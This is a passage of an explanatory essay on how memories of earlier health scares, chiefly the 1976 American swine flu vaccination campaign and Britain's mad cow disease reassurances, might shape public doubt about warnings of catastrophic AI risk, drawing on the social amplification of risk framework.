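# How earlier health scares shape public doubt about catastrophic AI risk

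## How public alarm about a hazard grows, fades and affects the next warning

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Some AI researchers and company leaders warn that this could happen within the lifetimes of people alive today. Many people who hear these warnings remember at least one earlier scare, such as those over swine flu in 1976 or 2009, mad cow disease, a pesticide on American apples, SARS or COVID-19. A scare here means a period of public alarm about a hazard, however serious the hazard proved to be.

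Whether earlier health scares made people doubt warnings of an AI catastrophe needs testing. A popular explanation is that experts predicted disasters that never happened, so the public now discounts anyone who predicts another. But authorities played down some of those hazards until people had died, and someone who remembers false reassurance has no obvious reason to dismiss a new warning. Doubt about AI catastrophe may also have little to do with health scares.

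### How a scare spreads

Researchers who study public alarm often start from the social amplification of risk framework, or SARF. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed it to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes cause intense concern and heavy economic damage. Risk analysts usually multiplied the probability of an event by the size of its harm. By that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths equals one certain death. Most people do not treat the two alike. They also care whether they chose the exposure, whether they can influence the risk, how familiar it is and whether it could end in catastrophe.

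The authors' main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania. They judged that the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation, reduced reactor operation worldwide and strengthened opposition to nuclear power. They thought it might even have raised concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. In contrast, the public showed little interest in indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, although scientists had documented its danger well.

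SARF borrows its vocabulary from communications theory. A risk event, such as an accident or the discovery of pollution, gives off signals. Amplification stations, which can be scientists, government agencies, newspapers, campaign groups or friends, receive these signals and pass them on. Each station can change the message when taking it in and again when rewording it. Amplification means that concern grows along the way, and attenuation means that it shrinks.

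Scientists can alter the message about a hazard before it reaches the public. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used against pests in soil and grain. Public concern about contaminated food and groundwater was high, and the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. Politicians, reporters and the public therefore heard from the start about cancer from tainted food and water, but nothing about exposure through the air.

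Kasperson and colleagues suggested seven steps that a station goes through. They offered them as a hypothesis, and a food scare from the same paper makes them easier to follow. Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a prestigious cheese, because of bacterial contamination, and ordered its incineration. A shopper abroad who came across the story might go through the steps like this:

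1. Filter the news, taking in only part of what is on offer.
2. Decode it, working out that "contamination" means a germ in the cheese.
3. Draw inferences, often by a mental shortcut: if the Swiss cheese is bad, the French version may be too.
4. Attach values to it, for example that somebody ought to have protected customers.
5. Talk to family and colleagues, to interpret the news and check it.
6. Form an intention to carry on buying the cheese or to stop.
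7. Act on that intention, alone or with others.

French cheesemakers at first celebrated their rivals' trouble, but so many shoppers stopped buying the cheese that worldwide consumption fell by more than 25 percent across all producers. This is a ripple effect, in which a scare has consequences for other places, industries, institutions or later hazards. Researchers compared it to the rings that spread from a stone dropped in a pond.

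SARF divides the process into two stages, the transfer of information and the response of society. Four attributes matter in the first stage: volume, dispute among experts, dramatization and symbolic connotation. Heavy coverage can raise alarm whether or not it is accurate, partly because it reminds people of past accidents and management failures. Reassurance does not simply cancel out that alarm, and Kasperson and colleagues cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. Dispute among experts makes the public less sure that anyone understands the hazard and lowers the credibility of official spokespeople. Dramatization raises alarm through vivid possibilities. During the Three Mile Island accident, a report that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days frightened people around the world. Symbolic connotation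 is what a word brings to mind, as "nuclear energy" may call up a mushroom cloud.

Several pathways then shape how society responds. People use mental shortcuts, called heuristics, and their values to decide which risks deserve attention. A hazard can become a cause in a political conflict between groups, whose members then tend to resist new information. A place or technology can also gain a bad image, or stigma, that leads people to avoid it, as happened to Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump.

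The remaining pathway, signal value, bears most directly on later warnings. An event's signal value is what people infer from it about future dangers, as distinct from the harm it did. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the families and friends of the dead, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory may cause a great deal, because people take it as evidence that nobody understands or controls the system and that worse will follow. Events with no casualties can have the same effect. When a regulator resigns on grounds of conscience, the public may conclude that the people in charge are hiding something. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, added that highly dreaded or poorly understood events are the most likely to have ripple effects, possibly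 reaching unrelated technologies and institutions.

The response to a hazard can also change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are by far the riskiest phases of running a reactor. Too little concern also adds to the danger, because people who underrate a hazard do less to protect themselves.

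Alarm fades when people hear less about a hazard, though perhaps not completely. In Britain, media attention to genetically modified food rose after worrying but unpublished research findings. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes a study by Frewer, Miles and Marsh that tracked public opinion during that episode. Perceived risk rose with the coverage and appeared to fall as the coverage declined, but the perceived benefits of the food stayed low for at least a year. So a scare can still affect people's opinions after the fear has gone, and those opinions may influence how they respond to the next warning.

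### What the framework cannot settle

The idea of social amplification of risk drew objections in the same issue of *Risk Analysis* that introduced it. The anthropologist Steve Rayner argued that the word "amplification" implies that experts supply a correct signal, which society then distorts. The sociologist Arie Rip asked whether anyone should try to counteract amplification at all. Busby and Onggo (2012), in *Managing the social amplification of risk*, restate the worry behind both commentaries. When experts disagree or know little, it is hard to speak of a true level of risk, and a risk manager who tries to correct the public may be the one who is mistaken.

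Kasperson and colleagues had already rejected the premise of Rayner's charge, writing that there is no "true" risk separate from a socially "distorted" one, and that public response is part of what determines how large a risk is. They even described amplification as a corrective. The losses after Three Mile Island were real, and a calculation that counted only radiation deaths missed them. But the same paper opens with the puzzle of risks that technical experts assess as "relatively minor", and it lists radon as an underestimated risk. Both descriptions treat the experts' estimate as the standard. Rayner's charge is unfair to the view Kasperson and colleagues stated, but fairly accurate about how they, and many who followed them, used the idea.

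Busby and Duckett (2012), in *Social risk amplification as an attribution*, propose that amplification is something people attribute to one another to explain why others respond differently, rather than a fact about the hazard. The evidence comes from interviews and focus groups on outbreaks of animal diseases that can infect humans, with about seventy people, among them farmers, vets, mothers of young children, virologists, officials and journalists. Busby and Onggo report that each group tended to keep its own view and to explain other views as exaggerated or underplayed. They had expected lay people to correct their first impressions against expert statements but found no evidence that they did. Some participants thought the media had sensationalised bird flu, while virologists thought the media had understated it out of ignorance.

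SARF therefore gives no basis for calling a scare "overblown". *It was like the Titanic*, an essay on the blog of the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research institute, notes that researchers often look for amplification by counting news stories or posts. But there is no scale for deciding how many are too many, and no midpoint separates amplification from attenuation. People often agree on whether the public worried too much or too little only after disaster has struck or passed by. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of the American opioid epidemic that had the same problem. SARF helped the researchers understand why the public response was muted before 2011 and why attention grew afterwards, but they could not use it to judge whether either response was appropriate.

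Critics also complain that SARF explains scares only after the fact. They say it fits nearly any outcome, since loud coverage, expert disputes and distrust are easy to find once one knows that a scare took place. Its proponents called it "fledgling" in 1988 and left its predictive power to the test of time, and Kasperson and colleagues still described it in 2022 as a framework, not a theory. Defenders reply that a framework can be useful by organising evidence and suggesting hypotheses. Some parts of SARF have been tested. Moussaïd and colleagues passed messages along chains of ten people and found that the messages became shorter, less accurate and less alike, and Jagiello and Hills (2018) ran a similar experiment that began with balanced information. Results like these support particular parts of the framework, but they do not show that a given scare was bound to happen, and a history that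 uses SARF to explain a scare should state that limit.

### Two tests for an overblown scare

Judging whether a scare was overblown or underplayed requires a test from outside SARF, and two are available. The outcome test is whether the harm matched the forecast. The evidence test is whether the response was reasonable given what people knew, or could have known, at the time. People often confuse the two, although they can lead to sharply different verdicts.

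Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and fully prevents a loss of 50 units. On average, the precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is above 1 in 50, or 2 percent. An official who faces a 5 percent probability should therefore act. If that estimate is right, the feared event will not occur in 19 cases out of 20, with or without the precaution, and the warning will be a false alarm. Judging these warnings by outcome would make all 19 seem overblown, even though the evidence justified each of them.

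In real cases, officials don't have a reliable figure like 5 percent, and precautions can do harm of their own. The evidence test therefore has to cover the size and side effects of the response as well as the decision to respond, and whether officials changed course as better evidence came in. The outcome test is easier to apply, and most people probably use it when they look back, because they remember whether the plague came and not how probable it was in February. For a catastrophe that has not happened, such as one caused by AI, only the evidence test is available.

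The distinction also affects how many past alarms count as mistakes. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner (2013) collected 88 health and environmental cases that various writers had presented as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67 percent or more, that the activity did not pose it. Four cases met this test: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a maize blight in the southern United States. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the science remained unsettled for another third.

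The figure of four out of 88 is easy to misuse because Hansen and Tickner used strict criteria. They were writing for a European Environment Agency series on early warnings that governments had ignored, and an alarm had to lead to regulation to count. They therefore excluded the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, although it frightened many parents. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but it leaves out some of the scares that matter most to public memory. The count does show that critics' lists of overblown scares are unreliable. Hansen and Tickner suspect that some of the labelling was deliberate, part of an effort by certain industry groups to discredit precaution.

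The outcome test can also mislead because successful prevention makes the original warning look mistaken, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. Suppose scientists forecast 10,000 deaths from a disease if nobody acts, and a vaccination campaign then prevents 95 percent of them. Five hundred people die, so the forecast looks twenty times too high even though it was correct. The test has to compare the harm with what was forecast under the measures people actually took.

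Some writers in the 1990s held that acid rain, one of the 88 cases, posed little or no threat to American forests and lakes. In 1996 a federal research programme concluded that most forests showed no known damage, but that acid deposition had harmed sensitive spruce and fir forests at high elevation and that the damage might spread if deposition did not fall. The limited extent of the damage therefore did not prove that the warning had been wrong.

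Anyone whose prediction has failed can invoke the paradox, because "it would have happened if we had not acted" can be said of any predicted disaster that does not occur. The claim is credible only with independent evidence that the measures worked, such as their timing or the outcome in a comparable place that did not take them. Timing matters because a measure introduced after the danger had receded cannot have averted it.

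### Four ways one scare can affect the next warning

A past scare could weaken belief in the people who give warnings. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to a warning because earlier ones were false alarms. Whether it shows up in measured behaviour is a separate question. Busby and Onggo suggest how it could happen. Many of the people they interviewed had no direct knowledge of a disease, so they judged the sources instead and adjusted what each one said for its supposed habit of exaggerating or understating. In the simulation based on these interviews, actors remember one another's past responses and correct for them. A public that thinks an agency doubles its risk estimates will halve the next figure it hears, and if the agency then responds with stronger warnings, it confirms the suspicion. The two sides' responses drift apart, and in some versions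 anxiety stays higher and economic activity lower after the outbreak is over. The model has only two actors, so it shows only that this kind of discounting could produce such results.

A past scare could also make people more vigilant. Kasperson and colleagues argued in 1988 that dramatic accidents make a hazard easier to remember and imagine, which makes it seem riskier, and that direct experience can help people avoid harm. They added that experience can also reassure people, as it does with driving. Vigilance is therefore most likely when the earlier scare involved real harm and the new hazard resembles the old one. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so any vigilance about one has to come by analogy, from a pandemic or from fiction.

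There is better evidence that distrust may carry over from one technology to another. Cox, Pidgeon and Spence (2022) re-analysed public workshops in Britain on removing carbon dioxide from the air. The participants lived hundreds of miles from the sites of fracking, the fracturing of underground rock to release gas, and from the protests against it. According to the UK Energy Research Centre's summary, *Fracking may have impacted public trust in new technologies*, they often brought it up unprompted. They complained, "but they told us it was safe", and this lowered their trust in assurances about carbon removal.

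A later survey and set of focus groups suggest that distrust of one technology spreads to others that seem similar. UKERC's *Fracking controversy 'spills over' to other technologies* (2023) reports that bad opinions of fracking spread to deep geothermal energy, which also involves drilling far underground. After a prompt to think about fracking, nearly half of the survey sample thought worse of geothermal energy because of it, though most participants still accepted it conditionally. People who were reminded of fracking liked hydrogen made with renewable electricity more, because it seemed so different. A virus and a computer program have little perceived likeness, but health scares and AI warnings could both come from the same governments, scientists and press.

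Participants in the fracking studies had lost faith in reassurances. If that distrust spread to AI, people would be less inclined to believe a company that says its systems are safe, and might be more inclined to believe warnings of catastrophe. Scares that the public remembers as overblown and those it remembers as underplayed could both reduce trust in experts but push opinion about AI in opposite directions.

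The last route is through officials, who may fear blame. An official whose unnecessary precaution once wasted money or damaged their reputation may wait longer the next time, whatever the public believes. This is a plausible conjecture with little evidence so far, since Kasperson and colleagues mention blame only in passing, as one of the things that seem to determine how far an event's indirect damage goes. Fear of blame could also make officials act sooner. Busby and Onggo describe staff in one government agency who felt they had to correct farmers for underplaying a disease and consumers for exaggerating it. Officials in that position can expect criticism from either side, and the memory of an inquiry into avoidable deaths is at least as frightening as the memory of unused vaccine.

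## Swine flu in the United States, 1976

The American swine flu campaign of 1976 is one of the four cases that met Hansen and Tickner's strict definition of a false alarm. The government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a pandemic that never came, and the vaccine probably caused several hundred cases of a paralysing illness. The fullest account is Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). Neustadt, a scholar of the American presidency, and Fineberg, a physician, interviewed most of the people involved. Their study was commissioned by Joseph Califano, the health secretary who inherited the programme and who had also replaced David Sencer, the official who proposed it. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and Donald Millar, who had run the programme day to day, defend the decision and concede some of the mistakes.

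### Thirteen sick soldiers

In January 1976 many new recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, came down with respiratory infections. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most samples contained A/Victoria, the ordinary flu strain of the time. But on 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that Sencer directed, identified a swine flu virus in four cases, including the dead man's. Army doctors later isolated it from a fifth soldier, and blood tests indicated eight more cases. Antibody levels in a sample of recruits suggested that as many as 500 had caught the virus, though Sencer and Millar put the figure at more than 200.

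Flu specialists had good reasons to worry. The virus had evidently spread from person to person, on a scale nobody had reported since the 1920s. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. Its surface proteins differed from those of the circulating strain, and leading experts assumed that a pandemic followed any such change. They also believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people worldwide, including 500,000 in the United States. That same week Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's most respected flu researchers, argued in the *New York Times*, on the basis of three dates, that pandemics arrived every eleven years and that the next was due soon.

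Officials at first agreed to keep quiet until they knew more. Sencer then called a press conference for 19 February, on the grounds that the story was about to leak. The next day's *New York Times* raised the possibility that the 1918 virus had returned, and NBC showed old photographs of people in masks. No laboratory could test how deadly the virus was, and nobody at the CDC had any particular reason to think it was as deadly as the 1918 strain. But the comparison made a small outbreak seem like a strong warning of something much worse. By March, investigators had searched the rest of New Jersey, other army camps and other countries and found no further spread between people.

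### From a small chance to a certainty

On 10 March the CDC's outside advisers on vaccination met in Atlanta. None of them thought a pandemic impossible. Most told Neustadt and Fineberg afterwards that they had privately put the chance that the virus would spread at between 2 and 20 percent. Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely but expected a mild one. Nobody gave a number aloud or separated the chance that the virus would spread from the chance that it would kill on the scale of 1918. The probability of another 1918 was the product of the two, which would be 1 in 2,500 if each chance was 2 percent and 1 in 25 if each was 20 percent.

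Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, asked what developments, both in the disease and in the preparations, would lead the government to stockpile the vaccine instead of preparing to vaccinate everyone. According to a reporter who was there, he got no answer. Sencer, who was chairing the meeting, did not press for one. His staff had already rejected stockpiling because a vaccine takes two weeks to produce immunity, and they thought air travel would spread the flu faster than clinics could respond.

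Three days later Sencer finished a memorandum for David Mathews, the secretary of health, education and welfare. He wrote that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu in the coming season, and he mentioned the deaths of 1918. He offered four options, three of them written so that they would be rejected. The fourth was to buy vaccine for the entire population and immunise 213 million people in three months, for about $134 million. He described the choice as "go or no go" and said it had to be made within two weeks, because manufacturers needed to secure fertilised eggs for growing the virus.

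When Mathews asked about the probability of an epidemic, an official told him it was unknown. Mathews took this to mean greater than zero, and thought no politician could later tell voters that a small risk had not been worth the money. On 15 March he wrote to the budget director that there was evidence "there will be a major flu epidemic this coming fall", and that projections put American deaths at one million. In five days, officials had turned a private estimate of 2 to 20 percent into a forecast that an epidemic would happen. Their amplification of the risk is unusually well documented.

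President Gerald Ford met his advisers on 22 March, during a hard fight for the Republican nomination. Some of them told him that if no pandemic came, people would remember their sore arms, and if one did, whatever he had done would look inadequate. One adviser believed that Ford could not reject the memorandum because somebody would leak it, and called it "a gun to our head". Nobody warned him about serious side effects or about insurance.

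Ford wanted to hear from scientists before he decided. On 24 March he met a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, rivals who had each developed a polio vaccine. He asked for a show of hands and every hand went up. He then offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone who preferred to raise doubts privately, but nobody came. One of the experts later regretted not telling him to hold off until the threat was real. Several others assumed that he had already made up his mind and that the meeting was for show.

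Ford, with Salk and Sabin beside him, asked Congress for $135 million to provide vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States". He said that no one knew how serious the threat could be. That evening CBS, whose first sources were experts inside the CDC, reported that some doctors and health officials thought the programme premature but were afraid to say so publicly.

### Delays, deaths and the end of the programme

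The plan ran into problems in the summer, when field trials showed that a single dose worked poorly in children, whom researchers regarded as the chief spreaders of earlier pandemics. Sabin now argued for storing the vaccine and training local volunteers to give it quickly if the virus came back. Sencer opposed him, state officials said their plans had gone too far to change, and most of the advisers agreed to continue.

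The manufacturers were also worried about lawsuits. In 1974 a federal appeals court had upheld a $200,000 award against the drug company Wyeth for not adequately warning the family of a baby who caught polio after a vaccination. Insurers feared the cost of defending thousands of baseless claims more than the awards themselves. In late June they announced that they would not cover the swine flu vaccine, and the manufacturers refused to bottle it without insurance.

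On 19 July Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed since March. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. By then most specialists thought a pandemic was becoming less likely each week, but Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a probability described as "unknown" cannot fall. Ford ordered the programme to continue.

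Congress was reluctant to help drug companies and insurers until a mysterious illness began killing people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For four days in early August, swine flu was a suspected cause. The CDC ruled it out on 5 August, but support for the liability bill had already grown, and Ford signed it a week later. It directed all claims over the vaccine to the federal government. Sencer and Millar believe that the dispute over liability did lasting damage, because the manufacturers' demand for protection suggested to the public that something was wrong with the vaccine.

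Vaccination started on 1 October. Ten days later three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died in Pittsburgh soon after receiving shots at the same clinic. The county and nine states suspended vaccination, and news agencies began to keep a national count of deaths. Millar explained that among every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74, ten to twelve die on any given day, so some were bound to die just after a flu shot. Tests found nothing wrong with the batch. Ford and his family received their shots on television. CDC staff had foreseen coincidental deaths, but officials had not warned the public, partly because they thought a warning would discourage people from getting vaccinated.

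In the third week of November a Minnesota doctor reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after vaccination. In this rare and sometimes fatal illness, the immune system damages the nerves, causing weakness or paralysis. More cases followed in Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey, and the CDC surveyed neurologists in eleven states. By January, in the CDC's data, vaccinated people appeared to be about eleven times as likely to develop the syndrome as unvaccinated people. The risk was only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death about 1 in 2 million.

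More than 40 million people had received the vaccine in ten weeks, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* (2022) puts the total at over 45 million, with one additional case of the syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated. These figures imply about 450 additional cases, and the earlier estimate of fatal risk implies roughly 20 deaths. In a pandemic, a risk of that size would have been easy to accept. But there were only a handful of swine flu cases that autumn and winter, mostly in people who had been near pigs. Officials could not yet state the risk on a consent form, so they suspended the programme on 16 December, and mass vaccination never resumed.

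### The diagnosis and the defence

Neustadt and Fineberg attribute the decision to overconfidence in theories "spun from meagre evidence", and reject the common explanation that Ford was chasing votes. They argue that what individual experts already wanted reinforced this overconfidence. Kilbourne hoped to show the country the value of preventive medicine. Reuel Stallones, another adviser, saw a chance to raise the standing of epidemiology. Cooper had grown up with his father's stories of 1918. None of these motives was discreditable, but they all favoured the same decision.

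Sencer had also combined two decisions with different deadlines. Because of the egg supply, the government had to decide in March whether to make vaccine, but it could decide later whether to inject it. A single decision saved the White House some work, and Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, recalled the reasoning as "So why decide twice?" Neustadt and Fineberg think Sencer should have ordered the vaccine and made the start of injections depend on a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

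The remaining fault was the lack of a numerical probability. Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused to give one, and many doctors of their generation thought it unprofessional to put a figure on a judgment that laboratory evidence could not support. Neustadt and Fineberg reply that giving a number exposes the judgment behind it. If one adviser says 2 percent and another says 20, somebody will ask why, and both will have to explain their assumptions. If experts will not give numbers, the next best thing is to ask, as Alexander did, what evidence would make us change course, and to what.

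A warning should state how likely the danger is, when the people giving it will review it, and what would change their minds. Suppose Ford had said in March that advisers put the chance of a pandemic at about one in ten, that the government would make vaccine at once, and that it would review the evidence in September, after the Southern Hemisphere's winter. After six quiet months, the government would have lowered its estimate in public and kept the vaccine in refrigerators as planned. Instead, he announced vaccine for everyone, so any retreat looked like an admission of error. Headline writers might still have dropped the "one in ten", much as Mathews turned a possibility into a "will".

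Sencer and Millar answer that "it is better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction" when lives are at stake. The programme cost $137 million, less than $500 million in 2006 dollars, and they call the potential cost of a pandemic "inestimable but astronomical". They say officials feared the virus could spread faster than anyone could organise vaccinations. In 1918, an outbreak at an army camp in spring came months before the widespread epidemics of late summer, so a quiet April in 1976 did not rule out a later epidemic.

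In "Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program", David Sencer and J. Donald Millar concede that the decision to begin immunising on the strength of Fort Dix is "worthy of serious question and debate". They also regard Ford's personal role as a mistake, because a presidential initiative is harder to modify or stop. They are less convincing about the comparison with the 1918 pandemic, which they write that the CDC deliberately played down and a member of Mathews's staff introduced. Sencer's own memorandum linked the new virus to the one implicated in 1918 and gave the American death toll from that pandemic.

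Whether a later start could have worked is uncertain. One sceptical state commissioner claimed that his staff could have vaccinated everyone within reach in six weeks if the danger had become real. Nobody tested this, and the actual programme took ten weeks to reach about a fifth of the population. But that programme was asking people to protect themselves against a disease they could not see. When a single unexplained case appeared in Missouri in November, New York City, New Jersey and Connecticut reported more vaccinations.

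### Was it overblown?

Judged by its outcome, the 1976 swine flu scare was clearly a false alarm. The preparedness paradox does not explain why no pandemic occurred, because the virus had stopped spreading months before anyone received the vaccine, and it did not spread in countries that had vaccinated hardly anyone.

The evidence test leads to different conclusions about the two decisions that Sencer combined. Ordering vaccine in March was reasonable, because even the advisers' lowest estimates justified paying for protection against a disease that might have killed hundreds of thousands, and the egg deadline was real. Giving the vaccine to healthy adults in October was much harder to justify. By then the southern winter had passed without an outbreak, as had the late summer weeks when the 1918 pandemic turned deadly. The head of the CDC's surveillance centre expected some neurological complications.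 Although officials could not have known the rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome, they could have foreseen that even a rare side effect would be unacceptable if there was no disease to prevent.

To their credit, the people running the programme had built the monitoring system that detected the problem, and they stopped the vaccinations within about a month of the first Minnesota report. But the campaign had also taken staff and attention from other work, and a CDC official blamed it for a rise in measles.

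### What happened to later warnings

The clearest consequences were for the officials. Cooper left with the Ford administration, and Califano had ruled out keeping him, partly to signal a clean break. In February 1977 one of Califano's deputies told Sencer privately that the department would replace him. The news leaked three days later, during a televised meeting on flu vaccine, and reporters assumed that Califano had sacked him on the spot to distance himself from the programme. Califano said only that he wanted to choose his own director. A leading epidemiologist told Neustadt and Fineberg that Sencer "was canned for doing his job". Others in public health could have learned from this that raising an alarm was dangerous. It is plausible that fear of blame kept later officials quiet, but this episode does not show that it did.

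There is better evidence of an effect on Congress. When a new strain called Russian flu reached the United States in early 1978, Califano proposed federal money for about 30 million doses, aimed at people at high risk. Some members of a Senate health subcommittee scoffed at a programme "from the same folks who brought us swine flu". By March neither the Senate nor the House subcommittee had approved a bill, although the House members were also waiting for a report on liability. Neustadt and Fineberg predicted that for some years listeners would accuse the CDC of crying wolf whenever it proposed something new in preventive medicine, and the senators' reaction is the closest thing to confirmation of this.

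During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, health authorities monitored vaccination more closely for side effects, which *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines*, a study of seven European countries, attributes to the experience of 1976. In April 2009, as the new virus appeared, Salon's *The last great swine flu epidemic* (2009) retold the 1976 story and openly mocked doctors who had stayed worried after the earlier virus stopped spreading. Pacific Standard's *The Swine Flu Vaccine*, written during the vaccination drive, claimed that 1976 "casts a giant shadow". Experts looked to the 1976 programme for lessons. Fineberg discussed its relevance with the World Health Organization's journal in *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), and the Institute of Medicine (2010) reprinted Sencer and Millar's defence of it in a volume on the new pandemic.

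Medical writers were still citing the episode during the COVID-19 years, mainly to help readers weigh rare side effects. *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events* (2021) includes it among historical examples that might help in judging new vaccination programmes. The lesson there is about vaccine safety, which is separate from whether to believe a pandemic warning, since someone could easily distrust the vaccine and still fear the disease.

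Evidence of a lasting change in public trust is much weaker. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* attributes some of Americans' reluctance about vaccines to the campaign, and the summary of Fineberg's interview mentions that public health credibility suffered. These are assertions by later writers, not results from surveys that compared trust before and after. Polls from 1976 measured awareness of the programme and attitudes to the shot, which are narrower than public trust. In August, 93 percent of Americans had heard of the programme and just over half intended to get the shot, but that second share gradually fell after the Pittsburgh deaths. In November, more than half of unvaccinated New Yorkers told the *New York Times* that they thought the shot was unnecessary, which was a fair reading of the evidence by then.

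Neustadt and Fineberg wrote that doctors, journalists and members of Congress overwhelmingly remembered a "fiasco" or a "disaster", but that the net effect on the general public seemed small. It might even have been positive, since millions of people may have heard of flu shots for the first time, though they added that nobody had good information on this. Later retellings often leave out this difference between the public and the other groups. Americans under about 55 are too young to remember the campaign, so it could affect how they hear a warning about AI only through other people's accounts.

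## Mad cow disease in Britain and the dispute over GM food

Ten years after the American swine flu campaign, British officials faced an equally uncertain hazard and made the opposite mistake. Ministers and their advisers played down a small chance that a cattle disease could infect people and told the public that beef was safe. The disease did infect people, and it has killed 178 in Britain, according to *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (2025), the official count by the national surveillance unit, NCJDRSU. After the government admitted the link in 1996, some scientists forecast as many as 136,000 deaths.

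### The disease and the first precautions

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or BSE, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. Sick animals stagger and become nervous or aggressive, so the press called it mad cow disease. Their brains look like sponge under a microscope. Most researchers think the infectious agent is a prion, a misfolded protein that makes normal copies of the same protein misfold too. Ordinary cooking does not destroy the agent.

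Pathologists at the government's Central Veterinary Laboratory identified mad cow disease (BSE) in November 1986. About a year later the epidemiologist John Wilesmith traced it to meat and bone meal, a protein feed made from the remains of slaughtered animals, including cattle. The feed passed the infection from dead cattle to living ones for years before anyone noticed. Vets eventually confirmed more than 180,000 cases, but many more infected animals went to slaughter looking healthy. *BSE's epidemic proportions*, from innovations-report, gives a figure of about 500,000 infected cows in the British food chain between 1980 and 1989.

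The human form of mad cow disease is variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD). Ordinary Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease mostly affects older people and usually has no known cause. The median age at death from the variant was 28 (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*, 2003). Many patients first became depressed or withdrawn, then lost their balance, memory and speech, and died about a year after falling ill. All but one of the confirmed patients who were tested had inherited the same version of the prion protein gene from both parents (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, 2025). Roughly 40 percent of people of European ancestry have this genotype, called MM.

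The government took sensible precautions early. In July 1988 it banned farmers from feeding ruminant protein to cattle and sheep, and that August it ordered the slaughter of visibly sick cattle. In November 1989 it banned the organs most likely to carry the infection, such as brain and spinal cord, from human food. But some farmers used up old stocks of feed, and mills made cattle feed on the same machinery as pig and poultry feed, which could still legally contain cattle remains. Officials had assumed that a cow would have to eat a lot of infected material to fall ill, but later experiments showed that a piece the size of a peppercorn could be enough.

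### How "remote" became "safe"

In 1988 the government asked a working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to assess the danger BSE posed to people. Its best comparison was scrapie, a similar disease that British sheep had carried for more than two centuries without apparent harm to the people who ate them. If BSE had come from scrapie, as many then believed, it would probably be harmless to people too. The working party reported in February 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health. It added that if this judgment was wrong, the implications would be extremely serious.

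Over the next seven years, ministers and officials often repeated the Southwood report's judgment but left out its warning. In 2000, the public inquiry under Lord Phillips found that people had cited the report as established science, although it was a provisional opinion.

In May 1990 the comparison with scrapie became much weaker. Vets announced that a domestic cat had developed a spongiform encephalopathy, a type of disease nobody had seen in cats before, so BSE might be able to infect species that scrapie could not. Beef sales fell and some schools took beef off the menu. John Gummer, the agriculture minister, responded by offering a burger to his four-year-old daughter in front of the press. She turned it down and he took a bite. In the same week the chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, said that everyone, including children and hospital patients, could safely eat British beef.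 A headline in Prospect, a British magazine, later called Gummer's gesture "the iconic image of the BSE scandal".

Officials relied heavily on the statement that there was no evidence of beef harming anyone, which was true for years but told people very little about the risk. Roberts and colleagues estimate that vCJD takes about 12 years on average to produce symptoms in people with the MM genotype. Their model implies that only about one in a hundred of those who eventually fall ill will do so in the first six years. Someone infected in 1984 would almost certainly still have seemed healthy in 1990, when Gummer picked up the burger. There would have been hardly any human cases by then whether beef was harmless or had already infected most of the people it was going to kill.

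Officials in 1990 could not have known the 12-year figure, but they did know that kuru, a related disease that people in Papua New Guinea caught by eating dead relatives at funerals, could take decades to appear. So they had reason to expect that any harm from beef would take a long time to show. "No evidence of harm" is reassuring only if somebody has looked for harm in a way that would have found it, a point also missing from early statements about COVID-19.

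The claim that beef was safe also depended on slaughterhouses removing the banned organs properly. In 1995 inspectors on surprise visits found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses. That December, after a leading brain pathologist said he had stopped eating burgers, the prime minister, John Major, told Parliament that there was no scientific evidence that BSE could pass to people or that eating beef caused CJD.

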